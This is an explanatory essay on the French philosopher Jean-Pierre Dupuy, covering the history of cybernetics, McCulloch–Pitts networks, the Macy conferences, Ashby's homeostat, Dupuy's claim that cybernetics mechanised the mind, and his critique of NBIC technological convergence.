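# Jean-Pierre Dupuy on cybernetics, the mechanisation of the mind and technological catastrophe

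## Who is Jean-Pierre Dupuy, and what was cybernetics?

Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 1941) is a French engineer and philosopher who writes on the origins of cognitive science, the ethics of new technology and the prospect of catastrophe. Cognitive science combines psychology, neuroscience, computer science, linguistics and philosophy to study the mind. Dupuy traces it to cybernetics, while other histories often start later, with the computer and the idea that the brain works like one. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication through feedback and information in machines, animals and societies. A group of scientists in the United States began it in the 1940s. Dupuy holds that they aimed to show that the mind is a machine, and that the same aim survives in artificial intelligence and in plans to merge nanotechnology with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. He also proposed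 "enlightened doomsaying", a theory of how to act on a catastrophe that one knows of but does not believe in.

### An engineer who turned to philosophy

Dupuy studied at the École Polytechnique, the French state's leading engineering school, from 1960 to 1962 and at the École des Mines from 1964 to 1966, according to Stanford University's page *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*. In *Et l'Ouphipo fut*, Dupuy (2009) complained that only skill with equations counted at Polytechnique and that nobody cared about the paradoxes and quarrels of science. He said this was why he never became a physicist.

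In 1982 Dupuy and Jean-Marie Domenach founded the Centre de recherche en épistémologie appliquée (CREA) at the same school. Dupuy (2013), in *Je n’ai eu qu’un guide dans ma vie intellectuelle : ne pas m’ennuyer*, calls it the cradle of cognitive science in France, though its members also worked on economics and on moral and political philosophy. Mathematical modelling connected their work, at least at first. It could be applied to both markets and minds, and an engineering school could accept it as serious work. From the mid-1980s Dupuy also taught at Stanford for one quarter of each year.

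Dupuy names five people as his masters or intellectual peers. Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society, helped him break with the positivism of his engineering school, the belief that only scientific knowledge counts. René Girard, a literary critic who argued that people desire things because others desire them, gave him an anthropology of violence and the sacred, which CREA used to criticise the foundations of economics. Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese-born cybernetician, was his main link to the original group and to the theory of self-organisation, in which order emerges from the interaction of a system's parts without a plan imposed from outside. Dupuy took the biological side of that theory from Francisco Varela, a Chilean neurobiologist who had helped to found the study of systems that continually produce themselves. *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, Dupuy's essay for Metanexus, recounts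 that Varela came to work at CREA after his expulsion from Chile. Henri Atlan, a biophysicist and scholar of the Talmud, joined Varela in bringing the theory of self-organisation to France.

Dupuy set out his account of cybernetics in one book, which he rewrote several times. Véronique Havelange (1995), in *Article critique : Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Aux origines des sciences cognitives*, traces it to "L'essor de la première cybernétique" ("The rise of the first cybernetics"), a 133-page study published in CREA's own journal in November 1985. A completely revised version, *Aux origines des sciences cognitives*, came out in 1994. Princeton University Press published a further revised and enlarged version in English as *The mechanization of the mind* (2000), which MIT Press reissued as *On the origins of cognitive science* (2009). In every version, Dupuy works mainly from the records of the cyberneticians'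 meetings and pays unusual attention to what went wrong there, including misreadings, contradictions and ideas that nobody took up. His books on catastrophe run from *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) to *The War That Must Not Occur*, on nuclear war, which appeared in English in 2023.

### Feedback and purpose

The central idea of cybernetics is negative feedback, as in a thermostat. If the thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room cools to 18 °C, it detects the difference and turns the heating on. When the room is back at 20 °C, it turns the heating off. The system's output (heat) returns to it as an input (a temperature reading). Engineers call this feedback negative because it reduces the deviation from the set temperature. Positive feedback increases a deviation, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl.

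Craftsmen in antiquity already built machines that regulated themselves in this way. The abstract concept is much younger, as Seager (2011) points out in a review of *On the Origins of Cognitive Science*, and the cyberneticians hoped to build a general mathematical theory on it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, came to the subject through war work with the engineer Julian Bigelow. They tried to build a device that would aim anti-aircraft guns by extrapolating an aircraft's path to where it would be when the shell arrived. The project failed, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, credits it with turning Wiener's mind to purpose and to systems that act to reduce the difference between their current state and their goal.

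Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth set out the idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They proposed to study any object, living or not, through its outputs and their relation to its inputs, leaving aside its internal structure, and they sorted behaviour into kinds on that basis. A clock runs in good order but heads for no final state, so its behaviour is not purposeful. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful and uses feedback, because signals from the target keep correcting its course. A snake striking at a frog also has a goal, but the strike is too fast for it to correct by sight. Some feedback behaviour also includes prediction, as when a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

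Teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, was distrusted in science because it seemed to require a cause that comes later than its effect. Rosenblueth and his co-authors kept the word but used it to mean purpose controlled by negative feedback, which requires no such cause. The torpedo's present error steers it, and the mechanism can be as deterministic as any other.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also drew on a clinical case. When a patient with disease of the cerebellum is asked to lift a glass of water, the hand shakes harder as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. A feedback system that overcorrects behaves very similarly, overshooting, swinging back too far and then swinging more and more widely. They guessed from this that the cerebellum controls the feedback involved in voluntary movement. The guess was fruitful, but it rested on a likeness in outward behaviour,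 and their method deliberately left out the inside of the object. They counted behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", a definition they admitted was vague. It also requires someone to do the interpreting, and the early cyberneticians mostly ignored that person.

### A nerve cell that does logic

The other founding paper of 1943, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), dealt with what happens inside the organism. Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician, began from the "all-or-none" character of nerve cells, meaning that a cell either fires or stays silent. Firing can therefore stand for a true proposition and silence for a false one, and the wiring between cells can stand for the logical relations between propositions.

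Their idealised cell works in steps of equal length. It fires at the next step if enough of its excitatory inputs are active now to reach its threshold, θ, and none of its inhibitory inputs is active. For example, a cell might have two excitatory inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a weight of 1 and equal to 1 when active and 0 when silent. (In the original paper, the number of synapses serves as the weight.) This cell fires when x₁ + x₂ is at least θ.

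| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Fires at θ = 2 (AND) | Fires at θ = 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes |

With the same wiring, the cell computes "x₁ and x₂" at threshold 2 and "x₁ or x₂" at threshold 1. If x₂ is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, the cell computes "x₁ and not x₂". Larger formulas require several cells. To detect when exactly one of two inputs is active, one cell computes "x₁ and not x₂", a second computes "x₂ and not x₁", and a third, with threshold 1, fires if either has fired, so the answer arrives two steps after the inputs.

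McCulloch and Pitts applied the method to a real illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm, while longer contact feels cold. In their network, the cell for "cold" fires when the cold receptor has been active for two steps running. The cell for "warm" fires when the heat receptor has just been active, or when the cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago, so the wiring alone makes a brief cold touch feel warm. Networks with loops can do more, because activity can circulate in a loop indefinitely and carry a trace of the past.

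A result from logic made these little circuits look like a theory of the mind. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. The Church–Turing thesis, named after him and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that such a machine can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can. McCulloch and Pitts remarked at the end of their paper that a network of their cells, given a tape and the means to read and move it, can compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine.

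In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann, the mathematician who laid down the basic design of the modern computer, concluded that a suitable finite network can realise "anything that can be completely and unambiguously put into words". This is a problem for anyone who thinks that some mental ability is beyond all mechanism, because a network can have any ability they can describe exactly, and if they can't describe it exactly, it is unclear what they are claiming that machines lack.

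The argument is powerful but proves less than it seems to. As McCulloch and Pitts noted, a finite network without a tape falls short of a Turing machine. "Check whether the brackets in a text match" is a short and exact instruction, but no fixed network can carry it out for texts of every length, because the memory it needs has no upper limit. The Church–Turing thesis links an informal notion (a procedure) to a formal one (a machine), so it is not a theorem, although nobody has found a counterexample. Ezequiel Di Paolo notes in his *Book review* (2001) of Dupuy that the cyberneticians sometimes presented the thesis to audiences as a proven fact. Von Neumann thought the network might be too big to fit in a skull, and he found it far from clear that anyone could describe all of an organism's behaviour, rather than one piece of it at a time.

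McCulloch and Pitts did not think they had settled whether brains work this way. The cells in their model have fixed connections. Learning changes connections, so they replaced it with an equivalent network that does not change, but they warned that they did not regard this formal equivalence as "a factual explanation". Among physiologists, Ralph Gerard thought that chemical influences spreading through the tissue might matter as much as discrete firings, and Karl Lashley objected that real neurons are active all the time, not only when a signal arrives from the senses.

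### The Macy conferences

Many of these arguments took place face to face. According to the University of Illinois Archives' page *The Cybernetics “Thought Collective”*, the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, hosted ten conferences between 1946 and 1953, all but one of them in New York. McCulloch chaired them. The American Society for Cybernetics, in *The Macy Conferences*, lists twenty-one core members at the first meeting, in March 1946. They included Wiener, von Neumann, Pitts, Rosenblueth and Bigelow, as well as the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the psychologist Kurt Lewin, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. The only philosopher was F. S. C. Northrop, who found that the others had little interest in his questions and seldom spoke again.

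That first meeting brought together the ideas of the two 1943 papers. Von Neumann and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó opened with surveys of computers and of the nervous system. Wiener and Rosenblueth then discussed self-regulation and purpose, and McCulloch explained how networks of neurons could do logic. Gerard replied that the brain is much more "analog" than "digital", meaning that it is more like a continuously varying quantity than a set of switches. The group argued about this for years.

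The members took some time to agree on what their subject was. The first meeting was titled "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems", and the title changed twice in the next three meetings. In 1949 von Foerster, a newcomer with limited English, found the title daunting and suggested using the name of Wiener's recent book, *Cybernetics* (1948), instead. The others agreed enthusiastically, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

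By then, according to McCulloch's summary of the first nine meetings, the members had come to see that energy was "the wrong thing to consider" in problems of feedback, and that information was what mattered. In a thermostat, for example, the current in the wire may be tiny compared with the heat of the boiler, but it signals whether the room is warm enough. Once the members thought in terms of information, they could treat a nerve, a telephone line and a conversation as the same kind of thing.

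The biophysicist Max Delbrück, whom von Neumann had hoped to recruit, attended one meeting and later called it "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Wiener and von Neumann promised results for economics and political science, but no scholar from either field ever attended. Looking back, McCulloch conceded that the group had never reached unanimous agreement.

### The heirs, and the assumptions beneath them

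The meetings ended in 1953, and two lines of research grew out of them. One led to artificial intelligence and mainstream cognitive science. The leading doctrine there became cognitivism, the view that thinking is computation over symbols that represent the world. Dupuy complains that researchers in this line refused to acknowledge its origins in cybernetics. The other line was second-order cybernetics, which von Foerster started and which Ross Ashby, Gordon Pask and Humberto Maturana soon joined. Its members studied self-organisation and insisted that observers belong to the system they observe.

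In Dupuy's reading, as Havelange explains it, McCulloch saw a neural network as a device with inputs and outputs that served a predetermined task. The second-order cyberneticians saw it as an autonomous system with its own behaviour, worth studying for its own sake. They also addressed the role of the observer, which had been implicit in the 1943 definition of purpose. Participants in the Macy conferences had explicitly raised the problem of the observer only once, in 1949, when Kubie described the therapist's difficult position.

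Dupuy looks for what these researchers share in their assumptions more than in their results, using the philosopher Karl Popper's notion of a metaphysical research programme. This is a set of untestable presuppositions about the structure of the world, without which a science could not begin. In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy maintains that every science rests on such a programme, that it usually stays hidden, and that the philosopher's job is to uncover and then criticise it.

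Von Neumann's lecture contains a good example. He had no doubt that any particular piece of behaviour has a complete and exact description, and thought that denying this would be "a form of logical mysticism". Without that assumption, there would be little reason to expect a network of logical switches to capture a mind. But no experiment could refute it, since failing to find the description never shows that none exists. Dupuy therefore asks whether such assumptions are consistent with one another, and how accepting them would change people's idea of themselves.

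## Why does Dupuy say that cybernetics mechanised the mind?

Dupuy argues in his book that researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence took their core ideas from cybernetics and then disowned it. He also makes a philosophical claim, that the aim throughout was to show that human beings are machines. The historical and philosophical claims need different evidence, because researchers can adopt a method without adopting the purpose behind it.

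### A poorly loved parent

Dupuy calls cybernetics "A Poorly Loved Parent" in a chapter title, and his case for calling it a parent depends on the order of events. As Havelange explains, Dupuy starts with the logic of the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel showed how to turn statements of logic into arithmetic (1931) and Turing defined his abstract machine. Together these results meant that a machine for calculating with numbers could also manipulate symbols, so it could serve as a model of thought. McCulloch and Pitts then described the brain as a machine of the same kind. The physical computer came last, and von Neumann designed it with McCulloch and Pitts's networks in mind. If Dupuy is right, the theory of the mind as a machine came before the computer, which partly grew out of it.

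Other historians support much of this. Kay, in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, argues that McCulloch's work on neural nets led the "cognitivist turn" of the 1940s, which made the mind a respectable object of experimental science again. Piccinini (2004) points out that biophysicists were already doing mathematics on neural networks in 1943. What McCulloch and Pitts added was Turing's notion of computation, which they used to explain how nerve cells might produce mental functions. Andler and Khamassi (2025) give 1956 as the official birth date of AI but trace its basic ideas to work from the 1930s onwards. (Andler is not a wholly independent witness, since he published in CREA's journal in the 1980s.)

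The disowning is harder to explain, because cybernetics was not obscure. Vilalta, in *Modelizando a cognição*, cites a 1953 bibliography of 979 scientific titles on cybernetics and information theory, and an international association that had over a thousand members in 32 countries by 1956. That year the Dartmouth conference launched artificial intelligence under its own name, and cybernetics began to fade.

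According to Seager, Dupuy blames the cyberneticians' arrogance. They saw psychology as "a territory to be conquered", passed up chances to work with biologists, and repeatedly failed to solve real problems. By the end of the century, Dupuy remarks, practically the only discipline still holding cybernetic meetings was family psychotherapy. This explains why outsiders lost patience, but not why the direct heirs, who kept the ideas, would not acknowledge their source.

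This is Di Paolo's main complaint in his review of Dupuy. The book hardly discusses the early years of symbolic AI, in which programs reason by manipulating symbols according to rules, and Di Paolo thinks the answer lies there. Vilalta mentions some possible explanations, such as the shift of money and interest to the new computers and the later enthusiasm for an "information age". He also cites historians who think cybernetics disappeared because it had succeeded, and its ideas had spread into so many fields that nobody needed the name. If they are right, some of what Dupuy calls disowning was ordinary forgetting.

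Dupuy builds his history on four models: Turing's machine, feedback, the McCulloch–Pitts network and von Neumann's computer. Vilalta's own objection is that these leave out Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information, which measures information in bits regardless of its meaning, although Dupuy discusses it elsewhere in the book. Vilalta argues that brains and machines could not have become comparable, or exchanged anything, without this common code. Adding it would extend Dupuy's history more than overturn it, and Vilalta thinks it would also clarify what kind of cognition people now attribute to AI systems.

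### An open premise and a hidden one

Dupuy concludes that the aim of cybernetics was always "the mechanization of the mind, not the humanization of the machine". He says that it is a trap to ask whether a machine could ever think, and he imagines a cybernetician answering in the manner of Molière, by telling a lady who is proud of her thinking that she is "only a machine".

McCulloch is Dupuy's best example. Wiener drew loose analogies between brains and machines, but McCulloch held that organisms are machines. His paper for the 1948 Hixon Symposium, *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, partly complicates the picture, because it opens by predicting machines that would replace brains and threaten thinkers with "technological unemployment". McCulloch expected machines to do mental work, but he used the prediction to raise a question about people, which was why the mind is in the head. That fits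 Dupuy's view of where McCulloch's interest lay. The word "always" is still too strong, because an engineer can build a program that translates or plays chess without any opinion on what human beings are.

The cyberneticians openly held that the mind is a mechanism, and that the laws of physics could therefore explain mental activity. Di Paolo, following Dupuy, identifies a less obvious premise, that the mechanism must be a logical one. Springs and levers counted as mental only if someone could show that they functioned as a logical circuit.

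The cyberneticians relied on the Church–Turing thesis to get from one premise to the other, but the thesis does not justify that step. Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, calls it a myth that Turing set a limit on what any machine could compute. Turing's claim was about step-by-step procedures. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, concludes that the thesis does not support the theory that inner computations explain mental abilities. Even if a Turing machine could reproduce everything a brain does, the brain might not work by computing, just as Mars does not compute the orbit that astronomers compute for it. Whether the brain is a logical machine is therefore an empirical question, and physiologists had doubts about this from early on.

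### The critics at the Hixon Symposium

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) hosted the Hixon Symposium in September 1948. Caltech's *Hixon Symposium on Cerebral Mechanisms in Behavior* (1948), a programme from the meeting, lists McCulloch and von Neumann alongside Gerard, Lashley and the embryologist Paul Weiss. Wolfgang Köhler, a leader of Gestalt psychology, which studied perception in terms of organised wholes, also took part. Di Paolo retells their objections from Dupuy's book.

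The neurophysiologists complained that the mathematics went beyond the data. The modellers built formal systems on facts about nerves but seldom tested the results on real nervous systems. Gerard stressed chemical and hormonal influences on whole groups of cells. McCulloch could treat these influences as minor disturbances to the computation. Wiener looked for a compromise in which continuously varying quantities adjust a digital circuit.

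Lashley argued that because real neurons are constantly active, a stimulus only modifies a pattern already under way. The response therefore can't be worked out from the stimulus alone. Lancaster University's *Hixon symposium* says Lashley's paper at the meeting, on how behaviour is ordered in sequence, dealt a "body blow" to behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour as responses to stimuli. McCulloch's networks were open to a similar attack, because they too turned inputs into outputs.

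Weiss held that the basic property of a nervous system is its autonomy. A stimulus can trigger an organised pattern of activity, but the structure of the brain determines which patterns are possible. Similarly, a push sets a pendulum swinging, but the pendulum's length determines the rate.

Köhler accepted mathematics, but he wanted the mathematics of fields, as in physics, rather than the logic of separate units. McCulloch and Pitts had used their networks to explain how people recognise a general form such as a square. Köhler instead looked for electrical fields in the brain with the same structure as the object perceived, in which single cells hardly mattered. His theory was a dead end, but several of his criticisms were sound. The logical networks could not account for colour perception or for figural aftereffects, in which staring at one shape distorts the look of the next.

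All four could make these points without denying that the brain is a physical mechanism, because they were disputing what kind of mechanism it is. Di Paolo points out an irony in Dupuy's history, which is that the critics of cybernetics in 1948 were the ones defending autonomy, self-organisation and circular causation, ideas people now associate with cybernetics. Di Paolo adds that mainstream cognitive science had still not fully answered some of these objections in 2001.

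### Ashby's homeostat

The next challenge came from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who presented the homeostat, an analog machine he had built in 1947, at the ninth Macy conference in March 1952. Asaro explains in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the machine has "essential variables" that must stay within a set range, much as an animal must keep its temperature within limits to survive. If one of them leaves the range, the machine changes its other settings at random until the essential variables are back in range, and then keeps those settings.

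An ordinary thermostat wired backwards would keep heating a room that was already too warm. One built on Ashby's principle would start changing its own connections once the room became too hot, and would stop when it happened on a wiring that cooled the room. It would do this without reasoning about the room or knowing which change would help, although an observer might say that it had learned to control the temperature.

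Ashby could train the homeostat to respond in a desired way by punishing it. Di Paolo reports that this shocked the other cyberneticians, who suspected a trick. He thinks their reaction revealed the hidden premise. They believed that a mechanism could produce a mind, but they expected the steps inside the machine to match the steps of thought. Ashby had instead produced purposeful behaviour from parts that Di Paolo calls "dumb and directionless".

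In 1952, Ashby showed the early cyberneticians a system that found its own stability. Dupuy wrote that this left the "paleo-cyberneticians dumbfounded and defenseless", and that it ended one era in the history of cybernetics and cognitive science and began another. He dates second-order cybernetics from this event. Di Paolo agrees that it began a new phase for cybernetics, but he doubts that cognitive science or AI ever learned from it. Researchers in both fields kept looking for mechanisms that mirror thought, and hardly anyone challenged this until dynamical theories of cognition appeared in the 1990s. If AI and cognitive science inherited the first cybernetics almost intact, as Dupuy claims, the era did not end for them in 1952, and Di Paolo's dating fits better than Dupuy's own.

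The homeostat is also seriously limited by its random search. Ten two-way switches have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have over a billion. If only one combination works, adding switches soon makes the search hopeless. Ashby showed that a system can adapt without reasoning, but he did not show that blind trial and error could produce anything as complicated as a human mind.

### The quarrel with Heidegger

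In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy asks what all this did to people's idea of themselves, and argues against the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger used "metaphysics" to mean the search for an ultimate foundation on which everything else depends. Older thinkers had found it in God, but modern thinkers, from Descartes on, put man in God's place, as a being who is conscious of himself and makes things happen as he wills. Everything else then becomes material for human purposes, so Heidegger thought humanism was the problem and technology expressed it. He saw cybernetics as the extreme case because it calculates in order to govern. Wiener had taken its name from the Greek for "steersman".

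Dupuy finds it puzzling that Heidegger's followers, who were very influential in France after the war, borrowed heavily from cybernetics. Many of them wanted to get rid of the conscious, willing subject, so if cybernetics was the height of humanism, they should have avoided it. They borrowed from it most in structuralism, which explained minds and cultures through impersonal structures like those of language.

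A cybernetic feedback device seemed able to imitate everything that people attribute to the will. The Macy group made fun of Kubie, its psychoanalyst, for defending the Freudian unconscious. Dupuy says the group saw the unconscious as a conjuring trick rather than an insult to human dignity, because it put a second, hidden subject with beliefs and desires underneath the conscious one.

The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan took a similar view a few years later. Freud had noticed that some patients repeatedly put themselves in situations that hurt them, and he explained this by a death wish. Lacan translated Freud's term for the compulsion as "automatism of repetition", which in Dupuy's reading replaced the wish with a machine that repeats itself for no reason. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss located symbolic thought in unconscious structures of language that operate without anyone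 intending them. He was looking for thought without a thinker, and the cyberneticians seemed to have shown that it was possible.

For Dupuy, cybernetics was both the height of humanism and its demolition. He compares the mind that mechanises and the mind that is mechanised to the two ends of a seesaw. A scientist who treats the mind as an artefact gains the prospect of redesigning it, and so rises towards the position of a god, while the mind treated this way sinks to the level of an object. Dupuy sees the same thing in molecular biology. He thinks it is wrong to describe the genome as a computer program, yet the description helped to produce technologies that encourage people to feel like masters of their own genes.

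The seesaw explains how two opposed readings could both find support in the same texts, but it describes less well what the cyberneticians believed. According to Havelange, McCulloch knew that his work tended to eliminate the subject, and Wiener did not. Dupuy regretted that the cyberneticians did not realise how close their field came to "announcing the dehumanization of man".

Dupuy's position also seems to have changed. In the Metanexus essay he says that his task has been to defend humanism against the excesses of science. But in the 1994 edition of the book, Havelange found him praising cybernetics for having the formal means to think about "processes without a subject" and suggesting that "a mind without a subject" might be its most significant contribution to philosophy. She was puzzled that he also called cybernetics a failure, because formal models and the elimination of the subject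 were flourishing in genetics, economics and cognitive science, so by his standards it had succeeded. She suspected that his disappointment was an unwitting admission that these ideas lead to despair.

N. Katherine Hayles had worked on the same archive for *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), though Dupuy discovered her book only after his own came out in English. Both admired McCulloch, von Foerster and Varela, among others. Dupuy called their interpretations compatible, perhaps complementary, but also "richly diverse or even divergent". He wrote about antihumanism, which political philosophers in France had been debating for decades, rather than Hayles's subject, posthumanism, and left open how the two ideas are connected.

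### Can a machine choose its ends?

Dupuy builds on the seesaw to argue that technologies of the mind will force people to decide what to do with their own minds, and that for this they need some idea of what is worth doing. But if the mind is only a machine, he says, meaning is a mere appearance, and nobody can seriously base a choice on it. Nor can they base one on the mechanism, because it is blind. The human will is therefore left "dangling over the abyss". In his view, materialists who go on making choices unknowingly place themselves outside the world they claim to belong to.

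The weak step is from "a mechanism produces meaning" to "meaning is a mere appearance". A naturalist, who holds that minds are part of nature and open to scientific explanation, can accept the first claim and deny the second. Di Paolo compares intelligence to a car's speed, which is real but can't be found under the bonnet because it belongs to the whole car moving along a road. Di Paolo says that intelligence likewise belongs to a whole agent dealing with its surroundings, and that the parts inside need not be clever. The same could be true of choice, since a person weighs up reasons even though no nerve cell does. Explaining a process physically also doesn't cancel the standards that apply to it. An engineer can describe every current in a pocket calculator, and some of its possible answers will still be right and others wrong.

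Havelange also objects to an argument in the 1994 book, which she reconstructs roughly as follows. Genes and societies are not subjects, yet people can't help talking as if they were. So a thing can look like a subject without being one, and human beings may be in the same position. Havelange objects that this treats being a subject as all or nothing, when it comes in degrees. In her view, a cell can have a history and develop a kind of subjectivity without being conscious, and a society can decline without having a will. Forming an intention, in the sense of carrying out a series of actions to reach a goal set in advance, is an ability that scientists can identify and trace to a physical basis. If that is right, explaining the ability does not show that it is an illusion.

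This reply shows how a being made of mechanisms could have ends of its own, but not which ends are good. A complete account of why parents want to redesign their children would not settle whether they should. But a will outside nature would also need reasons for its choices, so rejecting mechanism does not show which ends are good either.

Dupuy also makes the more practical claim that people who see the mind as a machine become less able to take responsibility for their growing power over it. This could be true even if the naturalists are right about meaning, since people may draw bad conclusions from a correct theory. But it is a claim about how people behave, and in the essay Dupuy supports it only with philosophical argument.

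## Why does Dupuy object to merging nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science?

In 2002 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Commerce issued *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report on NBIC convergence, the proposed merging of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The editors, Roco and Bainbridge, believed the merger could unify science and greatly improve human abilities if ethics and social needs received proper attention. *When brains meet computer brawn*, a CNET article by Frauenheim (2002), listed some of the prospects: people might link their brains into a collective intelligence, live well beyond 100 and upload parts of their personalities to a network.

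Dupuy singles out a four-line credo in the report, which he compares to a haiku. In it, the cognitive scientists think of a thing, the nano people build it, the bio people implement it, and the IT people "monitor and control it". Because the cognitive scientists do the thinking, Dupuy concludes that the programme's metaphysics is theirs and that the programme inherited the contradictions of cybernetics. He argues in the Metanexus essay that these contradictions are now more dangerous, because cybernetics was a view of the world, whereas NBIC is "an entire program for acting upon nature and mankind".

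A slogan about who does what is weak evidence that the programme rested on a metaphysics. Nordmann (2007), in *Knots and Strands*, quotes better evidence from the report, a passage in which the editors hope that people will come to understand the world as "a hierarchy of complex systems rooted in the nanoscale". Guchet and Legallais (2019), in *Nanotechnology and Bioartificial Liver Engineering*, also find this assumption in the report, along with the promise that whoever can manipulate the smallest building blocks can rebuild everything made from them, including minds and societies. So the programme did rest on a metaphysics, but it may not all have come from cybernetics, since the idea that everything consists of small parts is much older.

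In *Les défis éthiques des nanotechnologies* ("The ethical challenges of nanotechnology"), Dupuy argues that the ideas behind nanotechnology unite the field and make its ethical questions new. He is replying to the science writer Philip Ball, who objected in 2003 that chemists had been rearranging atoms for two centuries and that nanotechnology raised no new ethical questions.

### Wiener's control and von Neumann's surprise

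In Dupuy's history, Wiener represents control and design, and von Neumann represents complexity and self-organisation. The cyberneticians wanted to design an autonomous machine and never worked out how. A designer decides what a machine will do, but an autonomous machine has to decide some of that itself.

Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, trace the NBIC programme to von Neumann's 1948 lecture on automata, rather than to the 1959 talk to which many people trace nanotechnology, in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined building substances atom by atom. In the lecture, von Neumann doubted that anyone could describe all of an organism's behaviour. This led him to suggest that someone could describe exactly how people recognise a triangle whatever its size and position, but that the shortest description of their whole ability to see that things look alike might be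 the wiring of the network that has it. If so, it is pointless to announce that a network can produce the behaviour, because nobody can say what the behaviour is without describing the network.

For example, one simple arithmetic rule is to halve a whole number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Repeating this takes 10 steps to reach 1 from 26, but 111 steps from 27. Although the rule is simple, the easiest way to find out what it does is to run it.

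Von Neumann also conjectured that automata below a certain threshold of complexity can only produce things less organised than themselves, while those above it can produce automata more complex than themselves. He supposed that a structure also becomes simpler than a description of what it can do at this threshold. He predicted that builders of automata would soon be as helpless before their creations as people are before complex natural phenomena. He proved none of this and had no exact measure of complexity.

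Dupuy derives a new kind of engineering from the conjecture. Engineers have traditionally started with a function and designed a structure to perform it. They can also start with a complex structure, taken from nature or built as a network of artificial neurons, and explore what it can do. Dupuy's example is the genetic algorithm, in which programs compete and the best performers leave more copies. The resulting programs work very well, but nobody can explain why. Anyone who wants to create life must want it to produce something radically new, so such engineers will consider it a success when their creations surprise them. Dupuy quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly's view that a technology's power is "proportional to its inherent out-of-controlness". These engineers would lose control deliberately, unlike the sorcerer's apprentice, who lost it by mistake.

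This argument conflates being unable to predict a system with being unable to control it. Ashby's homeostat settled on wirings that nobody had chosen, yet it kept its essential variables within the range Ashby had set. Someone who breeds genetic algorithms decides what counts as good performance and can discard the rest. In another of Dupuy's examples, Israeli scientists in 2003 used DNA as a scaffold for transistors made from carbon nanotubes. One of them spoke of bringing biology "to self-assemble an electronic device". Dupuy finds the odd grammar revealing, since nobody can self-assemble something else. But the scientists used the DNA to put the nanotubes where they wanted them, so their work is closer to Wiener's approach than to von Neumann's.

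The argument is stronger for products that could reproduce and spread outside the laboratory. Dupuy and Grinbaum admit that self-replicating machines may never exist, but argue that the ideas driving a technology have effects whether or not anyone builds it.

### Ashamed to have been born

Dupuy draws on two philosophers of the 1950s to explain what attracts people to such a programme. Hannah Arendt wrote in *The Human Condition* (1958) that scientists who hoped to make life artificial were rebelling against human existence as "a free gift from nowhere", which they wanted to exchange for something they had made themselves. Two years earlier, her first husband, Günther Anders, had used the term Promethean shame for his idea that human beings are "ashamed to have been born instead of made".

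Dupuy thinks that the champions of NBIC feel the same shame. They promise immortality, but in his view their deeper objection is to birth, which nobody chooses and which happens for no reason. He also draws on Jean-Paul Sartre's argument that free people are always reaching towards what they are not yet, while a thing simply is what it is. On this argument, people who had made themselves completely would be things and no longer free, so the attempt to become our own makers would end by making human beings obsolete.

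Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, gives the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was trying to stay alive until nanotechnology could make him immortal, as a real case of Promethean shame. But many people would like a better memory or a longer life without being ashamed that they were born rather than made. Sartre's argument also applies only to complete self-making, so it does not count against changes that leave people free to keep changing.

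Dupuy is more disturbed by the loss of the distinction between life and non-life. Synthetic biologists try to make living cells from scratch, and some of their admirers say this work shows there is no threshold between the two. At the nanoscale the distinction does disappear, since it is meaningless to call a DNA molecule alive. Dupuy says he is less troubled by scientists who claim to equal God than by those who modestly say they have done nothing special, because the modest ones make the distinction between life and death meaningless. He predicts that such a science could produce violence as horrifying as suicide terrorism.

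He gives no evidence for that prediction, and the step before it is also doubtful. A single water molecule is not liquid, but water still differs from ice. Similarly, a cat can be alive although none of its molecules is, and biologists who find no sharp boundary between chemistry and life can still tell a living cat from a dead one.

Supporters of NBIC tend to take such objections as a religious ban on "playing God". Dupuy replies that this confuses the Bible with the Greek myths in which jealous gods punish human pride. In the Bible, he argues, people help God to create the world. He retells a thirteenth-century Talmudic story, which he heard from Henri Atlan, in which the prophet Jeremiah succeeds in making an artificial man, a golem. In the story, this is the height of his wisdom, not a sin. But the golem points out that from now on nobody who meets a person in the street will know whether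 God or Jeremiah made that person. Jeremiah asks what to do, and the golem tells him to unmake it. He does so, and concludes that people should seek the knowledge needed to create a human being but not use it.

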